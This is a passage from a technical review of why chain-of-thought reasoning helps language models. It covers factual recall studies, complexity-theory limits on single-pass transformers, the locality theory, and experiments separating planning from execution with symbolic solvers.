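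Hard questions could cause both kinds of error, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. They plotted each question's accuracy after reasoning with false facts against its accuracy after reasoning with only true ones, and fitted a line. The slope was 0.84 on one set and 0.86 on the other. A slope of 1 would mean no difference if the line ran through zero. This evidence is weaker than it looks because some of the accuracies rest on as few as ten answers, and the resulting noise flattens a fitted line even when there is no real effect.

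In a simulation, keeping only reasoning whose facts were all true raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. These gains are modest, given that the method needs a web search to check the facts.

### Stored facts and recalled facts

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tests 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate facts that a model never stored from those it stored but can't retrieve. It shares two authors with Gekhman and colleagues' study, so the studies aren't fully independent.

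To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to that fact, typically about 100 words, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about it with reasoning off. The fact counted as stored if more than half of the model's answers on either task were right. To test recall, they removed the text and asked two direct questions and two reverse ones. If the fact was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the direct questions would ask where Oasis first played, and the reverse questions would ask which band played its first gig there. The fact counted as recalled only if most answers to each of the four questions were right.

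By this test, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts. With reasoning, they failed to recall only 11% or 12%. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't stored. Some facts that narrowly failed the recall test would probably have passed on a second try without reasoning, so reasoning may help less than these figures suggest.

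The storage test also looks like priming. Given a passage of related text that doesn't contain the answer, the strongest models produce nearly every fact. The passage may work because it supplies related facts or because it repeats the exact wording from training, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Reasoning raised recall by the most points for rare facts and reverse questions. The researchers conclude that reasoning helps most where direct recall is weakest, but weak recall also leaves more room for improvement. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, adjusts for this. Rare facts come from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, and popular facts come from the most visited fifth.

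| Stored facts | Recall without reasoning | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro, popular facts | 84.6% | 11.3 | 73% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, rare facts | 63.3% | 20.1 | 55% |
| GPT-5, direct questions | 82.9% | 12 | 70% |
| GPT-5, reverse questions | 74% | 19 | 73% |

Measured this way, reasoning helped less with rare facts than with popular ones, and about as much with reverse questions as with direct ones. The gains are still large in every row. More varied guessing doesn't explain them, because models trained to reason gave correct answers more consistently.

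*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) studied recall inside smaller models by identifying the neurons that contribute most when a model states a given fact. It then tested the models on questions that need two facts, such as who chairs the manufacturer of a certain car. Compared with stating each fact alone, these neurons were 8% to 13% less active when the model answered directly and 1% to 17% more active when it used chain-of-thought with solved examples. But writing the manufacturer's name also stores an intermediate result, so the experiment can't separate recall from storage.

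### Why longer reasoning stops helping

Turning reasoning on may help recall even if extending it doesn't. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied the length of reasoning in 14 models on three closed-book benchmarks. In most of the models, accuracy did not rise consistently with longer reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini generated more than eight times as many tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed. Zhao and colleagues add that reasoning can still do better than no reasoning.

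Longer reasoning also made some models more willing to guess, although most of the prompts told them to answer only when sure. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer, 95% of its new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had previously declined. In one case, it first suggested that something happened "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and became fairly sure of the date. Invented details can serve as cues, so they carry the same danger as false facts in priming.

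Zhao and colleagues give a formal reason for the limit. Let A be the correct answer to a question c, M the trained model and R its final response. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Without outside sources, the reasoning can draw only on the model, so

I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; M | c)

The response can't contain more information about the answer than the model already stores, which is I(A; M | c). If there are m equally likely answers, the chance of error is at least 1 − (I(A; M | c) + log 2) / log m. With 1,000 possible answers and no stored information, the model must be wrong at least 90% of the time, however long it reasons.

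The bound is consistent with the gains in recall, because the model already holds the stored facts. It also fits the finding that reasoning recovered far more of the stored facts than of the others. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a search tool on another benchmark, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0%. Without the tool, accuracy stayed the same despite nearly 20 times as much reasoning.

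Training can also improve how models reason about facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that telling reasoning models to think step by step significantly improved recall but not mathematics. Reinforcement learning on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, raised performance by 9.9% on that set but by only 0.6% on SimpleQA. This somewhat supports the idea that gains cluster in mathematics because developers trained for it, though the small improvement on SimpleQA suggests such training may not help much with harder facts.

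### Whether multiple choice hid the effect

A multiple-choice question lists the correct answer, so the model only has to recognise it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, nearly all the models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones in the closed-book format. In the multiple-choice format, none of the 13 did clearly worse on reverse questions, and nine did better. If listing the options makes retrieval much easier, it should also remove much of the benefit of reasoning.

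Sprague and colleagues could therefore easily have missed the effect, since most of their tests were multiple-choice and neither of the free-response sets isolated recall. StrategyQA requires stored facts, but each question combines several of them and needs only a yes-or-no answer.

The models differ as well as the format. The surveys covered prompted models, while the clearest gains in recall come from models trained to reason. The Wikipedia test has a multiple-choice version of every recall question, and its researchers ran each model with reasoning on and off. Comparing the gains on the same facts in both formats would show how much the format matters.

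Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 gained about 7 to 20 points in the two recall studies, compared with an average gain of 10.9 points on Sprague and colleagues' symbolic tasks. The models and scoring rules differ too much for an exact ranking, but if the surveys had included closed-book recall, its gains could well have been close to those on the symbolic tasks.

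## What theory says a model cannot do in one pass

Chain-of-thought can improve recall even when a question has no steps to carry out, but other problems take more steps the longer they get. For some of these, theorists have shown that no model with a fixed number of layers can answer every case without writing out steps, though most of the proofs rely on an unproven conjecture. They have also shown how written steps remove this limit, and in their proofs the model uses the steps as storage.

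### Five dancers and eight swaps

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eve start a dance with Paul, Quinn, Rosa, Sam and Tess, in that order. There are then eight swaps, and in each one two of the first five dancers exchange partners. A model has to work out who is dancing with whom at the end. If it uses chain-of-thought, it can list the partners in order after each swap.

| Swap | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eve |
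|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Paul | Quinn | Rosa | Sam | Tess |
| 1. Ana and Ben | Quinn | Paul | Rosa | Sam | Tess |
| 2. Ben and Dan | Quinn | Sam | Rosa | Paul | Tess |
| 3. Cleo and Eve | Quinn | Sam | Tess | Paul | Rosa |
| 4. Ana and Cleo | Tess | Sam | Quinn | Paul | Rosa |
| 5. Dan and Eve | Tess | Sam | Quinn | Rosa | Paul |
| 6. Ben and Cleo | Tess | Quinn | Sam | Rosa | Paul |
| 7. Ana and Eve | Paul | Quinn | Sam | Rosa | Tess |
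| 8. Ben and Dan | Paul | Rosa | Sam | Quinn | Tess |

Each new row is easy to write because it depends only on the row above and the next swap. The model copies three names and exchanges the other two, however long the list of swaps is.

A model that answers directly has to combine all the swaps in one pass. Their order matters, so it can't just count them. If Ana swaps with Ben and then Ben swaps with Dan, Ana ends up with Quinn. In the reverse order, she ends up with Sam. Coin flips are easier in this respect because only the number of flips matters.

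According to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), information can go through at most one stage per layer in a single pass. The model could save stages by combining swaps 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on at the same time, then combining the results in pairs, and finish after three rounds. A thousand swaps would take ten rounds. Unless there is a better shortcut, the number of rounds keeps growing slowly with the length of the list, so a long enough list will need more rounds than a model with a fixed number of layers can do in one pass.

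### Circuits of constant depth

Theorists compare a forward pass to a circuit, a network of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a depth that stays the same for inputs of any length and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) describes these as problems that enough processors working in parallel could solve in constant time. They include adding a long list of numbers and multiplying two long numbers.

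*The Parallelism Tradeoff* proves that a transformer with logarithmic precision stays inside TC0 when it answers in one pass. Logarithmic precision means that the number of bits used for each internal number grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is just enough to represent a position in the text. The paper attributes the limit to the parallel design that makes transformers practical to train at large scale, and predicts similar limits for other architectures with the same advantage.

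The limit depends only loosely on precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends it to precision far beyond what is practical. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues showed that a model with a constant number of bits, rounding after every addition as real hardware does, is limited to AC⁰, a smaller class without majority gates. On long enough inputs, such a model can't determine whether the number of ones is odd or even. They also proved the TC⁰ limit for fixed-point numbers with the same rounding and logarithmic precision, but left it open for floating-point numbers.

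The dancers' problem belongs to a class called NC1, whose circuits may get deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input length, as the pairing method does. According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), tracking rearrangements of five or more objects is NC1-complete, which means that any problem in NC1 can be converted into it. Allowing only swaps doesn't make the problem easier, because any rearrangement of five objects can be made with at most four swaps. If a model could handle lists of every length in one pass, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe they are different, but nobody has proved it.

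*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) shows that the five-object problem can be rewritten as a sequence of chess moves, so following a chess game from its moves is just as hard. It adds that a task's format can change its difficulty.

### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of steps it may write. Let n be the length of the input and t the number of written tokens. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they proved that

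TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

Here CoT(t) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can decide with t written steps. TIME(t) is the set that a Turing machine, the standard simplified model of a computer, can decide in time proportional to t. The symbol ⊆ means the set on the left is contained in the one on the right. So transformers with t written steps can decide every problem that a Turing machine can decide in about t steps, but no problem that would take it more than about t² + n² steps.

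| Written steps | Rough number for 1,000 input tokens | What the transformer can decide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Logarithmic | 10 | At most what a computer can decide with a logarithmic amount of memory |
| Linear | 1,000 | Everything a finite automaton can, including the dancers' problem |
| Quadratic | 1,000,000 | Whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links |
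| Polynomial | 1,000 raised to some fixed power | Exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states. It reads one symbol at a time, and its current state and the symbol determine the next state. For the dancers, the states are the 120 possible arrangements of partners and the symbols are the swaps.

The positive results assume idealised attention that spreads equally over the positions it selects, a mask that stops each position from attending to itself, and a slightly generalised normalisation step. The upper limits hold without these assumptions. The claim that linear steps add power also depends on TC0 and NC1 being different.

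To imitate a Turing machine, the model writes a token for each machine step, recording the new state, the symbol the machine wrote on its tape and the direction it moved. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that the model finds the machine's current position by adding up the earlier moves, then looks up what the machine last wrote there. Merrill and Sabharwal devised an encoding that lets attention match equal positions even when the model computed them at different points in the text. The written tokens hold the tracked state and the stored results, as the storage account describes.

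A logarithmic number of steps adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where it would help. Li and colleagues explain that a shallow circuit can try all the possible short chains in parallel and keep the consistent one. If each token is one of two symbols, ten tokens can form only 1,024 chains, but 1,000 tokens can form far too many to try.

Li and colleagues also proved that T written steps are enough for a transformer to simulate any circuit with T gates, however deep the circuit is, even at constant precision. At each step, the transformer looks up the values of two earlier gates, computes the next gate's value and writes it down, which takes only a few layers. The result allows a different transformer for each input length, so it is weaker than a proof about a single model that handles every length.

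Filler text doesn't raise the limit in this way, because no result returns through the dots to the first layer.

Li and colleagues then trained small transformers on a steady supply of new problems. When composing rearrangements of five objects, the models that wrote no steps were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. Only those that wrote the intermediate arrangements solved the task well. Training on steps also gives a model more information, so the researchers trained another group to predict the same intermediate results without writing them for later use. The models that wrote steps still did better, especially those with few layers. To score written steps, the researchers checked each prediction given the correct chain so far, rather than letting the model write freely. This probably didn't inflate the result, because they counted a chain as right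 only if every token in it was.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved similar results for evaluating expressions with brackets and solving sets of linear equations, two tasks closer to school mathematics. They used arithmetic modulo a prime so that each number fits in one token. If TC0 and NC1 are different, then for any fixed depth and any polynomial limit on width, some problem size is too large for a log-precision transformer to answer directly. The difficulty comes from how many operations must wait for the results of others, rather than from the total number of operations. With written steps, five layers are enough for expressions of any length, and four are enough for any number of equations.

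They also showed that a transformer that writes out intermediate steps can carry out a general form of dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving smaller ones in order and reusing their answers. For example, to count the single-letter edits needed to turn one word into another, it fills in a table where each entry depends on a few earlier entries. In their experiments on expressions, equations and two dynamic programming problems, models that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy. Models trained on step-by-step solutions learned all four tasks and handled longer inputs.

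### How many steps a problem needs

The table above shows what a model can do with a given number of steps, but some problems might be solvable in far fewer. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to the size of the input for parity (whether a string has an odd or even number of ones), multiplication, finding a median, and deciding whether a route exists through a network. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) gives their sharper minimum for networks without loops, the number of links times the logarithm of the number of points.

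The proof shows that if the chain is much shorter than the input, fixing some of the input symbols can determine the answer while a large share of them stay free. This is possible when the question is whether all the bits are 1, because a single 0 makes the answer no, but not with parity, where the last unknown bit can always change the answer.

These bounds don't depend on any unproven conjecture, but they apply only to an idealised transformer in which each attention head looks at exactly one position. Real attention can spread over many positions, and some transformers that do this can compute parity without writing any steps. Still, when Amiri and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on parity for strings of up to 500 bits, the models succeeded only if they wrote at least about every third running result. Writing dots instead helped much less, even with more dots than input bits.

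*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that no fixed amount of writing is enough to solve every problem. If r(n) is any well-behaved number of steps that is at least n, some problems cannot be solved in r(n) steps but can be solved if r(n) is raised to a power slightly above 1, such as 1.01. Earlier results already implied a gap between r(n) and its ninth power. If a small increase added nothing at one level, it would add nothing at the next, and repeating this up to the ninth power would contradict those earlier results. The proof shows that such problems exist but does not identify a familiar one.

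### From possible to actual

Most of these theorems concern the worst case. A model fails at a problem in this sense if it gets even one input wrong at some length, so it could still be right almost all the time. *Ceiling of a Task* gives a limit on accuracy itself. A fixed transformer run a constant number of times is a shallow circuit, so without the content of its chain, its accuracy can't exceed the best that any shallow circuit achieves, however it was trained. The paper tested this on problems like the dancers', for which that limit is known. Small transformers reached perfect accuracy at every length with a chain and fell to chance when the chain was erased.

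The theorems also don't specify how long an input must be before the limit matters. With the pairing method, a million swaps would take only 20 rounds, which might fit in a model with dozens of layers. So if a large model fails on eight swaps when it answers directly, it probably didn't learn the shortcut in training, rather than having too few layers. Depth is a more serious limit for problems with no known shortcut, such as repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder each time. Another example is working out everything that follows from a long set of if-then rules, which is close to the long deductions on which the surveys disagreed.

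Written steps can help even when one pass is enough in principle. Parity and multiplication are both in TC0, yet trained transformers struggle with them on long inputs. Amiri and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity, which is how often changing one input symbol changes the answer. A transformer can represent a highly sensitive function only with finely balanced weights, which training rarely finds. Writing out running results removes this difficulty because each step depends on only a few symbols. So a model may gain from writing out 38 × 47 because training did not find a one-pass solution, even though the model's depth allows one.

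A proof that a model can solve a problem by writing out steps doesn't mean that training will produce those steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (2026) studies a task in which the model has to follow a chain of links. A model that answers directly must get some questions wrong, but several ways of writing out the steps earn a high reward, from following the chain efficiently to taking a much longer path. Which one the model learns depends on the training.

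These theorems don't predict how much soft tasks should gain. They apply to functions that have one correct answer for every input and a way to make the input longer, and judging which cartoon caption is funniest has neither. They don't rule out a gain on soft tasks, since a legal argument could also have many points that each depend on the last. But they do explain why one would most expect large gains, like those the surveys measured, on symbolic tasks.

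### The number of steps or the number of states

Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, tested whether written reasoning in full-size models follows the serial length of a task. They described ten tasks as finite automata and varied the number of possible states and the run length, which is the number of transitions needed to reach the answer. In one task, footballers exchange positions during a match, so each exchange adds to the run length and more players mean more states.

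Lee and colleagues let each model write without a length limit, grouped its responses by length, and found the length at which accuracy was highest. This best length rose with run length, with an average correlation of about 0.8 over 11 models, but its average correlation with the number of states was only 0.23. They conclude that the extra tokens mainly help models keep track of state.

The difference is less clear in individual models. For Qwen2.5-32B, the correlations were 0.96 and 0.84, so both properties mattered. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the correlation with states was −0.88, and excluding that model raises the average from 0.23 to 0.34. A task about who is lying can't separate the two properties, because both equal the number of people.

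The storage account would predict a weak link with the number of states anyway. Going from five dancers to six raises the number of possible arrangements from 120 to 720, but adds only one name to each written row. Doubling the number of swaps doubles the number of rows the model has to write.

Lee and colleagues observed response lengths but didn't control them, so the pattern is only a correlation. To test whether the pattern was useful, they predicted the best length for new versions of each task and kept only responses close to that length. This raised average accuracy for 14 of 15 models, by up to 3.8 points. All ten tasks have exact rules, so the study can't show whether the same relation holds for tasks that require weighing considerations.

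### Linking what training kept apart

Written steps may also help when the problem is neither long nor serial. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) uses the example "What is the climate of France's capital?" An encyclopedia page about France names Paris as the capital, and the page about Paris describes its climate, but few pages connect France directly to the climate of its capital. A model trained on such pages may know both facts without having learned that direct connection. If it first writes that the capital is Paris, it can use each fact in turn.

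In general, suppose a model knows A and has to predict C, but training rarely showed the two together. If A affects C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A)

The sum runs over the possible values of B, and P(C | A) is the probability of C given A. Prystawski and colleagues considered a chain of variables where the training data contain only neighbouring pairs. They proved that an ideal learner with a mild pull towards treating all answers as equally likely gives more biased estimates for distant variables when it predicts them directly than when it goes through the variables in between.

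They tested this with ten artificial worlds, each a network of 100 yes-or-no variables that influence one another. A small transformer learned each world from a million samples, and the researchers kept 25 strongly related pairs from appearing together. When each sample showed a small group of variables that influence one another, the model estimated these pairs much better if it first wrote values for other variables that it chose. It did about as well as when the researchers chose the best ones for it. Writing irrelevant variables didn't help, so extra computation can't explain the improvement.

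Writing out steps gave almost no advantage when each training sample showed nearly all the variables. When samples grouped variables that didn't influence one another, the model never learned reliable links to combine. It directly predicted related pairs almost perfectly when they had appeared together in the local samples. The transformer was therefore deep enough to represent such relationships in one pass, but it lacked training on the pairs that never appeared together.

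In Li and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the models saw an unlimited supply of complete problems with answers, so missing connections in the data can't explain why they failed to compose rearrangements directly. The two theories therefore give different reasons for writing down an intermediate result. Both fit the storage account, but only Li and colleagues' theory requires a long computation.

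This second explanation, called the locality theory because it focuses on local training data, also predicts gains outside mathematics. Few documents mention both Aristotle and laptops, so a model should do better on a question connecting them if it first writes down when Aristotle lived and when laptops were invented. The theory could also apply to arithmetic, since the multiplication table appears in training text far more often than any particular product of two four-digit numbers. It doesn't easily explain the recall gains for popular facts, because a well-known book and its author often appear together. Prystawski and colleagues note that their results apply mainly to prompts without solved examples, and that the worlds they studied are much simpler than those language describes.

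## Separating planning from execution

The proofs about circuits and Turing machines start from an exactly stated problem. A model given a question in ordinary language must first turn it into such a problem, and written steps might help with that too. Sprague and colleagues therefore split the work on symbolic tasks into two stages. In planning, the model extracts the variables from the question and writes their relationships in a form a solver could run. In execution, it works through that specification to the answer.

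The storage account predicts that most of the gain comes from execution, because that is where the model produces intermediate results. A large gain from planning would fit the deliberation account better, since the model may have options to compare when it chooses how to set up a problem.

### One word problem, five ways

In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, but Kelly says Courtney overstated the number by 20%. If Kelly is right, 48 is 120% of the true number, so the true number is 40. The table shows a simplified version of what a model would write in each of the five settings.

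| Setting | Text before the answer | What works out the number |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | None | The model, without written steps |
| Chain-of-thought | 48 is 120% of the true number, and 48 ÷ 1.2 = 40 | The model, in writing |
| Plan, then direct answer | A program: actual = 48 / (1 + 0.20) | The model, without written steps |
| Plan, then written execution | The same program, then 1 + 0.20 = 1.2 and 48 ÷ 1.2 = 40 | The model, in writing |
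| Plan, then solver | The same program | A Python interpreter |

Here the planning is the tricky part. A model that takes 20% off 48 gets 38.4, however well it calculates.

The prompts in all five settings contained solved examples. For mathematics, the plan was a Python program, which the solver setting ran in an interpreter using PAL (program-aided language model). For logic, the plan was a set of first-order logic statements, which SatLM (satisfiability-aided language model) passed to Z3, an automated theorem prover. When a solver couldn't run a plan, the researchers marked a mathematics answer wrong and chose a random answer to a logic question.

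### Where the gain comes from

The table shows accuracy for two of the four models with full results. The ContextHub problems are from an easier level, and FOLIO is another set of logic questions in ordinary language. The last column gives the share of plans the solver couldn't run.

| Dataset and model | Direct | Plan, then direct | Chain-of-thought | Plan, then written execution | Plan, then solver | Unusable plans |
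|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 20.1% | 19.6% | 86.4% | 78.7% | 80.3% | 1.3% |
| GSM8K, GPT-4o mini | 32.8% | 39.3% | 94.2% | 92.0% | 90.5% | 1.5% |
| GSM8K-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 4.4% | 5.5% | 32.4% | 32.4% | 57.9% | 1.2% |
| GSM8K-Hard, GPT-4o mini | 12.3% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 51.5% | 70.4% | 1.4% |
| ContextHub deduction, Llama 3.1 8B | 23.0% | 55.8% | 73.0% | 64.8% | 84.2% | 11.8% |
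| ContextHub deduction, GPT-4o mini | 44.3% | 56.2% | 59.2% | 63.2% | 90.7% | 7.8% |
| ContextHub abduction, Llama 3.1 8B | 36.1% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 42.5% | 70.8% | 9.7% |
| ContextHub abduction, GPT-4o mini | 59.2% | 61.7% | 76.9% | 74.2% | 74.7% | 10.3% |
| FOLIO, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.6% | 54.2% | 56.7% | 55.7% | 54.2% | 28.6% |
| FOLIO, GPT-4o mini | 64.0% | 63.5% | 70.4% | 70.4% | 62.6% | 25.1% |

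On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, chain-of-thought raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 61.4 points, while a plan alone raised it by 6.5. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the gains were 57 and 3.1 points. If anything, this comparison overstates the benefit of planning, because the plan is itself written text that breaks the problem down. But the plan is a program that contains none of the values the model has to work out, so the model still has to calculate them all without writing out the steps. The result also counts against the view that chain-of-thought helps by providing extra computation, because the program puts many tokens between question and answer, yet accuracy hardly changes.

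On deductive problems, by contrast, a plan alone supplied 32.8 of Llama 3.1 8B's 50 points of gain and 11.9 of GPT-4o mini's 14.9. Once a model has restated an easy deductive problem as formulas, the inference left may be short enough to do in one pass. Writing the plan is then part of the reasoning, so separating the two stages shows little about which one matters. The direct-answer scores on this set are also an unreliable baseline. Mistral 7B, a weaker model, scored 59.2% when it answered directly but 45.8% to 49.5% in the three settings where it wrote something first and then worked out the answer itself.

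Sprague and colleagues claim only that, on many datasets and models, a plan does not account for most of the gain from chain-of-thought. Their results support this claim for mathematics, but are too mixed to support it for logic.

### Approximating a solver

The solver gave the best accuracy in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, including all eight on GSM8K-Hard and ContextHub deduction. Sprague and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought is "a poor (but universal) approximation" to a solver. A model writing out steps can attempt any question, including those that can't be put into a solver's formal language, but it makes calculation errors that a solver doesn't. The researchers add that a better tool usually exists for the problems where chain-of-thought helps most.

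FOLIO shows the advantage of a method that can be used on every question. Chain-of-thought beat the solver there for all four models, and the solver couldn't run 16.7% to 46.8% of the plans, depending on the model. FOLIO has three possible verdicts, so about a third of the random guesses that replaced those plans should have been right. On that assumption, the solver gave the correct verdict for about 72% of GPT-4o mini's usable plans, slightly above the 70.4% from chain-of-thought, although the questions the model managed to formalise may have been easier. Chain-of-thought also beat the solver for three of the four models on GSM8K, where nearly all the plans ran. Some of those plans must have been wrong, and models may plan better in prose than in Python.

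The solver's results also help explain why larger numbers hurt accuracy. GPT-4o mini lost 42 points from GSM8K to GSM8K-Hard with chain-of-thought and 20 with the solver. Python adds large numbers as reliably as small ones, so perhaps half of the chain-of-thought loss doesn't come from calculation errors. That half could come from stories that stop making sense with huge numbers, or from errors in the answer key.

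In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, He and Wang (2025) found that a solver helped only when a problem left little unstated but had many combinations to search. It greatly improved results on puzzles that require repeated backtracking. Given an example of a suitable program, the small model CodeLlama-13B beat GPT-4o on hard Zebra puzzles, in which clues determine facts such as who lives in which house. On short deductions, GPT-4o did better without the solver. This conflicts with the ContextHub results, where the solver was 31.5 points ahead of GPT-4o mini's chain-of-thought, so the solver's advantage probably depends on the model and on how easily the wording translates into logic.

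### Planning without writing

If a model can set up a simple word problem in its hidden states, a written plan will add little, even though the answer depends entirely on the planning. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* by giving models each stage separately. One problem asks how much Weng earns for 50 minutes' work at $12 an hour. To test planning, they asked for the expression 12 × (50/60) without its value, or for the same expression with letters in place of numbers. To test execution, they supplied the expression and asked for its value. The table shows the gain from chain-of-thought on GSM8K, averaged over one Llama 3 model and three Qwen2.5 models.

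| Task | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Solve the whole problem | 62.8 |
| Calculate a given expression | 58.7 |
| Write the expression with numbers | 17.6 |
| Write the expression with letters | 6.7 |

The models had plenty of room to improve on expressions with letters, but chain-of-thought produced only a small gain. Llama 3 8B got 45.7% of these expressions right when it answered directly, and chain-of-thought added 11 points. Qwen2.5 32B got 76.8% right and gained 1.3 points. This makes the result better evidence than the five-setting experiment that written steps do little for planning of this kind. The gain for expressions with numbers is harder to interpret. Qwen2.5 14B gained 21.6 points with numbers and 1.1 with letters, although the relationships in the problems were the same, so it may have struggled to write the sum without calculating it.

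Cheng and colleagues also looked for the two stages inside a single forward pass. On problems with one operation, Llama 3 8B identified the operation at around layers 13 and 14, moved the numbers into place at layers 15 and 16, and calculated the answer at around layer 18. When they copied the hidden state for "x − y" into a problem about 5 + 3, the answer changed from 8 to 2. The model therefore planned without writing out any steps, though these problems were far simpler than most of GSM8K.

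### Execution in reasoning models

Newer models gain even more from written execution. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) removed planning by supplying both the plan and the facts. The prompt pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99 and lists which words to look up. The model has to add their values. Without written steps, even large general models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't handle more than six words with 80% accuracy. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Sinha and colleagues note that a model could in theory add the numbers in parallel, so their result doesn't establish a limit on what one pass can do.

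Because errors accumulate, small improvements in each step can produce large differences in length. At a constant accuracy p per step, with no corrections, a model has an even chance of finishing a task of about

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Real models don't keep a constant accuracy, however. When the researchers put wrong answers into the earlier turns of a conversation, general models made more mistakes later on, while Qwen3 models with reasoning on did not.

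Sinha and colleagues use this to reinterpret *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which found that reasoning models failed at similar points in long puzzles even when given the solution algorithm. They argue that if the models already had the plan, they must have failed in execution. A simple version of this account, with a constant chance of error on each move, doesn't explain why one model failed sooner on a longer puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a pile of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12.

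### When finding the method is the hard part

Sprague and colleagues could only use datasets whose problems a model can translate into programs or logic, and in grade-school problems the plan mostly follows from the story. Planning may be easy in such problems but still determine whether a model succeeds on other tasks.

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested models on a task that requires a procedure but doesn't supply one. Several blocks start unstacked, and the model has to list the moves that build a given stack. It can do this by finding the bottom block and adding the others in order. The table shows accuracy on 261 of these problems, with prompts ranging from general to narrow.

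| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| No examples, told to think step by step | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Examples that justify each move, in a form usable for any planning problem | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Examples of an algorithm for any block problem | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Examples of building a stack from blocks on the table | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

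Telling the models to think step by step hardly helped, and neither did examples that explained why each move was legal. Accuracy rose when the examples contained a procedure for moving blocks. As with the job assignments in MuSR, the models could partly follow a method they were given but rarely came up with one by writing out their reasoning.

In Stechly and colleagues' table, GPT-4 did almost as well with the general algorithm as with the narrowest prompt, and Claude did better with the general algorithm. These results don't support the paper's emphasis on the narrowest prompt as the only one that produced anything near the full improvement. The paper shows more convincingly that accuracy fell sharply on stacks taller than the two or three blocks used in the examples, whichever prompt the models received.

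They attribute such failures to trouble learning the procedure rather than trouble carrying it out. Their evidence comes from long arithmetic expressions in which every intermediate result is a single digit. Five models solved all 118 possible one-step problems, but GPT-4 Turbo, the model given the long expressions, still failed on many of them. This inference is weak because evaluating a long expression also requires finding the innermost bracket and copying the rest correctly, and Sinha and colleagues found that near-perfect accuracy on a first step didn't last. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) likewise reports that models lose track of the blocks while they carry out a plan.

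A 2026 study separates the two abilities more carefully. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave 1,040 formal planning questions to open models of up to 27 billion parameters, answering directly or with reasoning on. They then tested how many separate abilities were needed to explain which questions each model got right. The best balance of fit and simplicity came from a model with two abilities, in which the chance of a correct answer is

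p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

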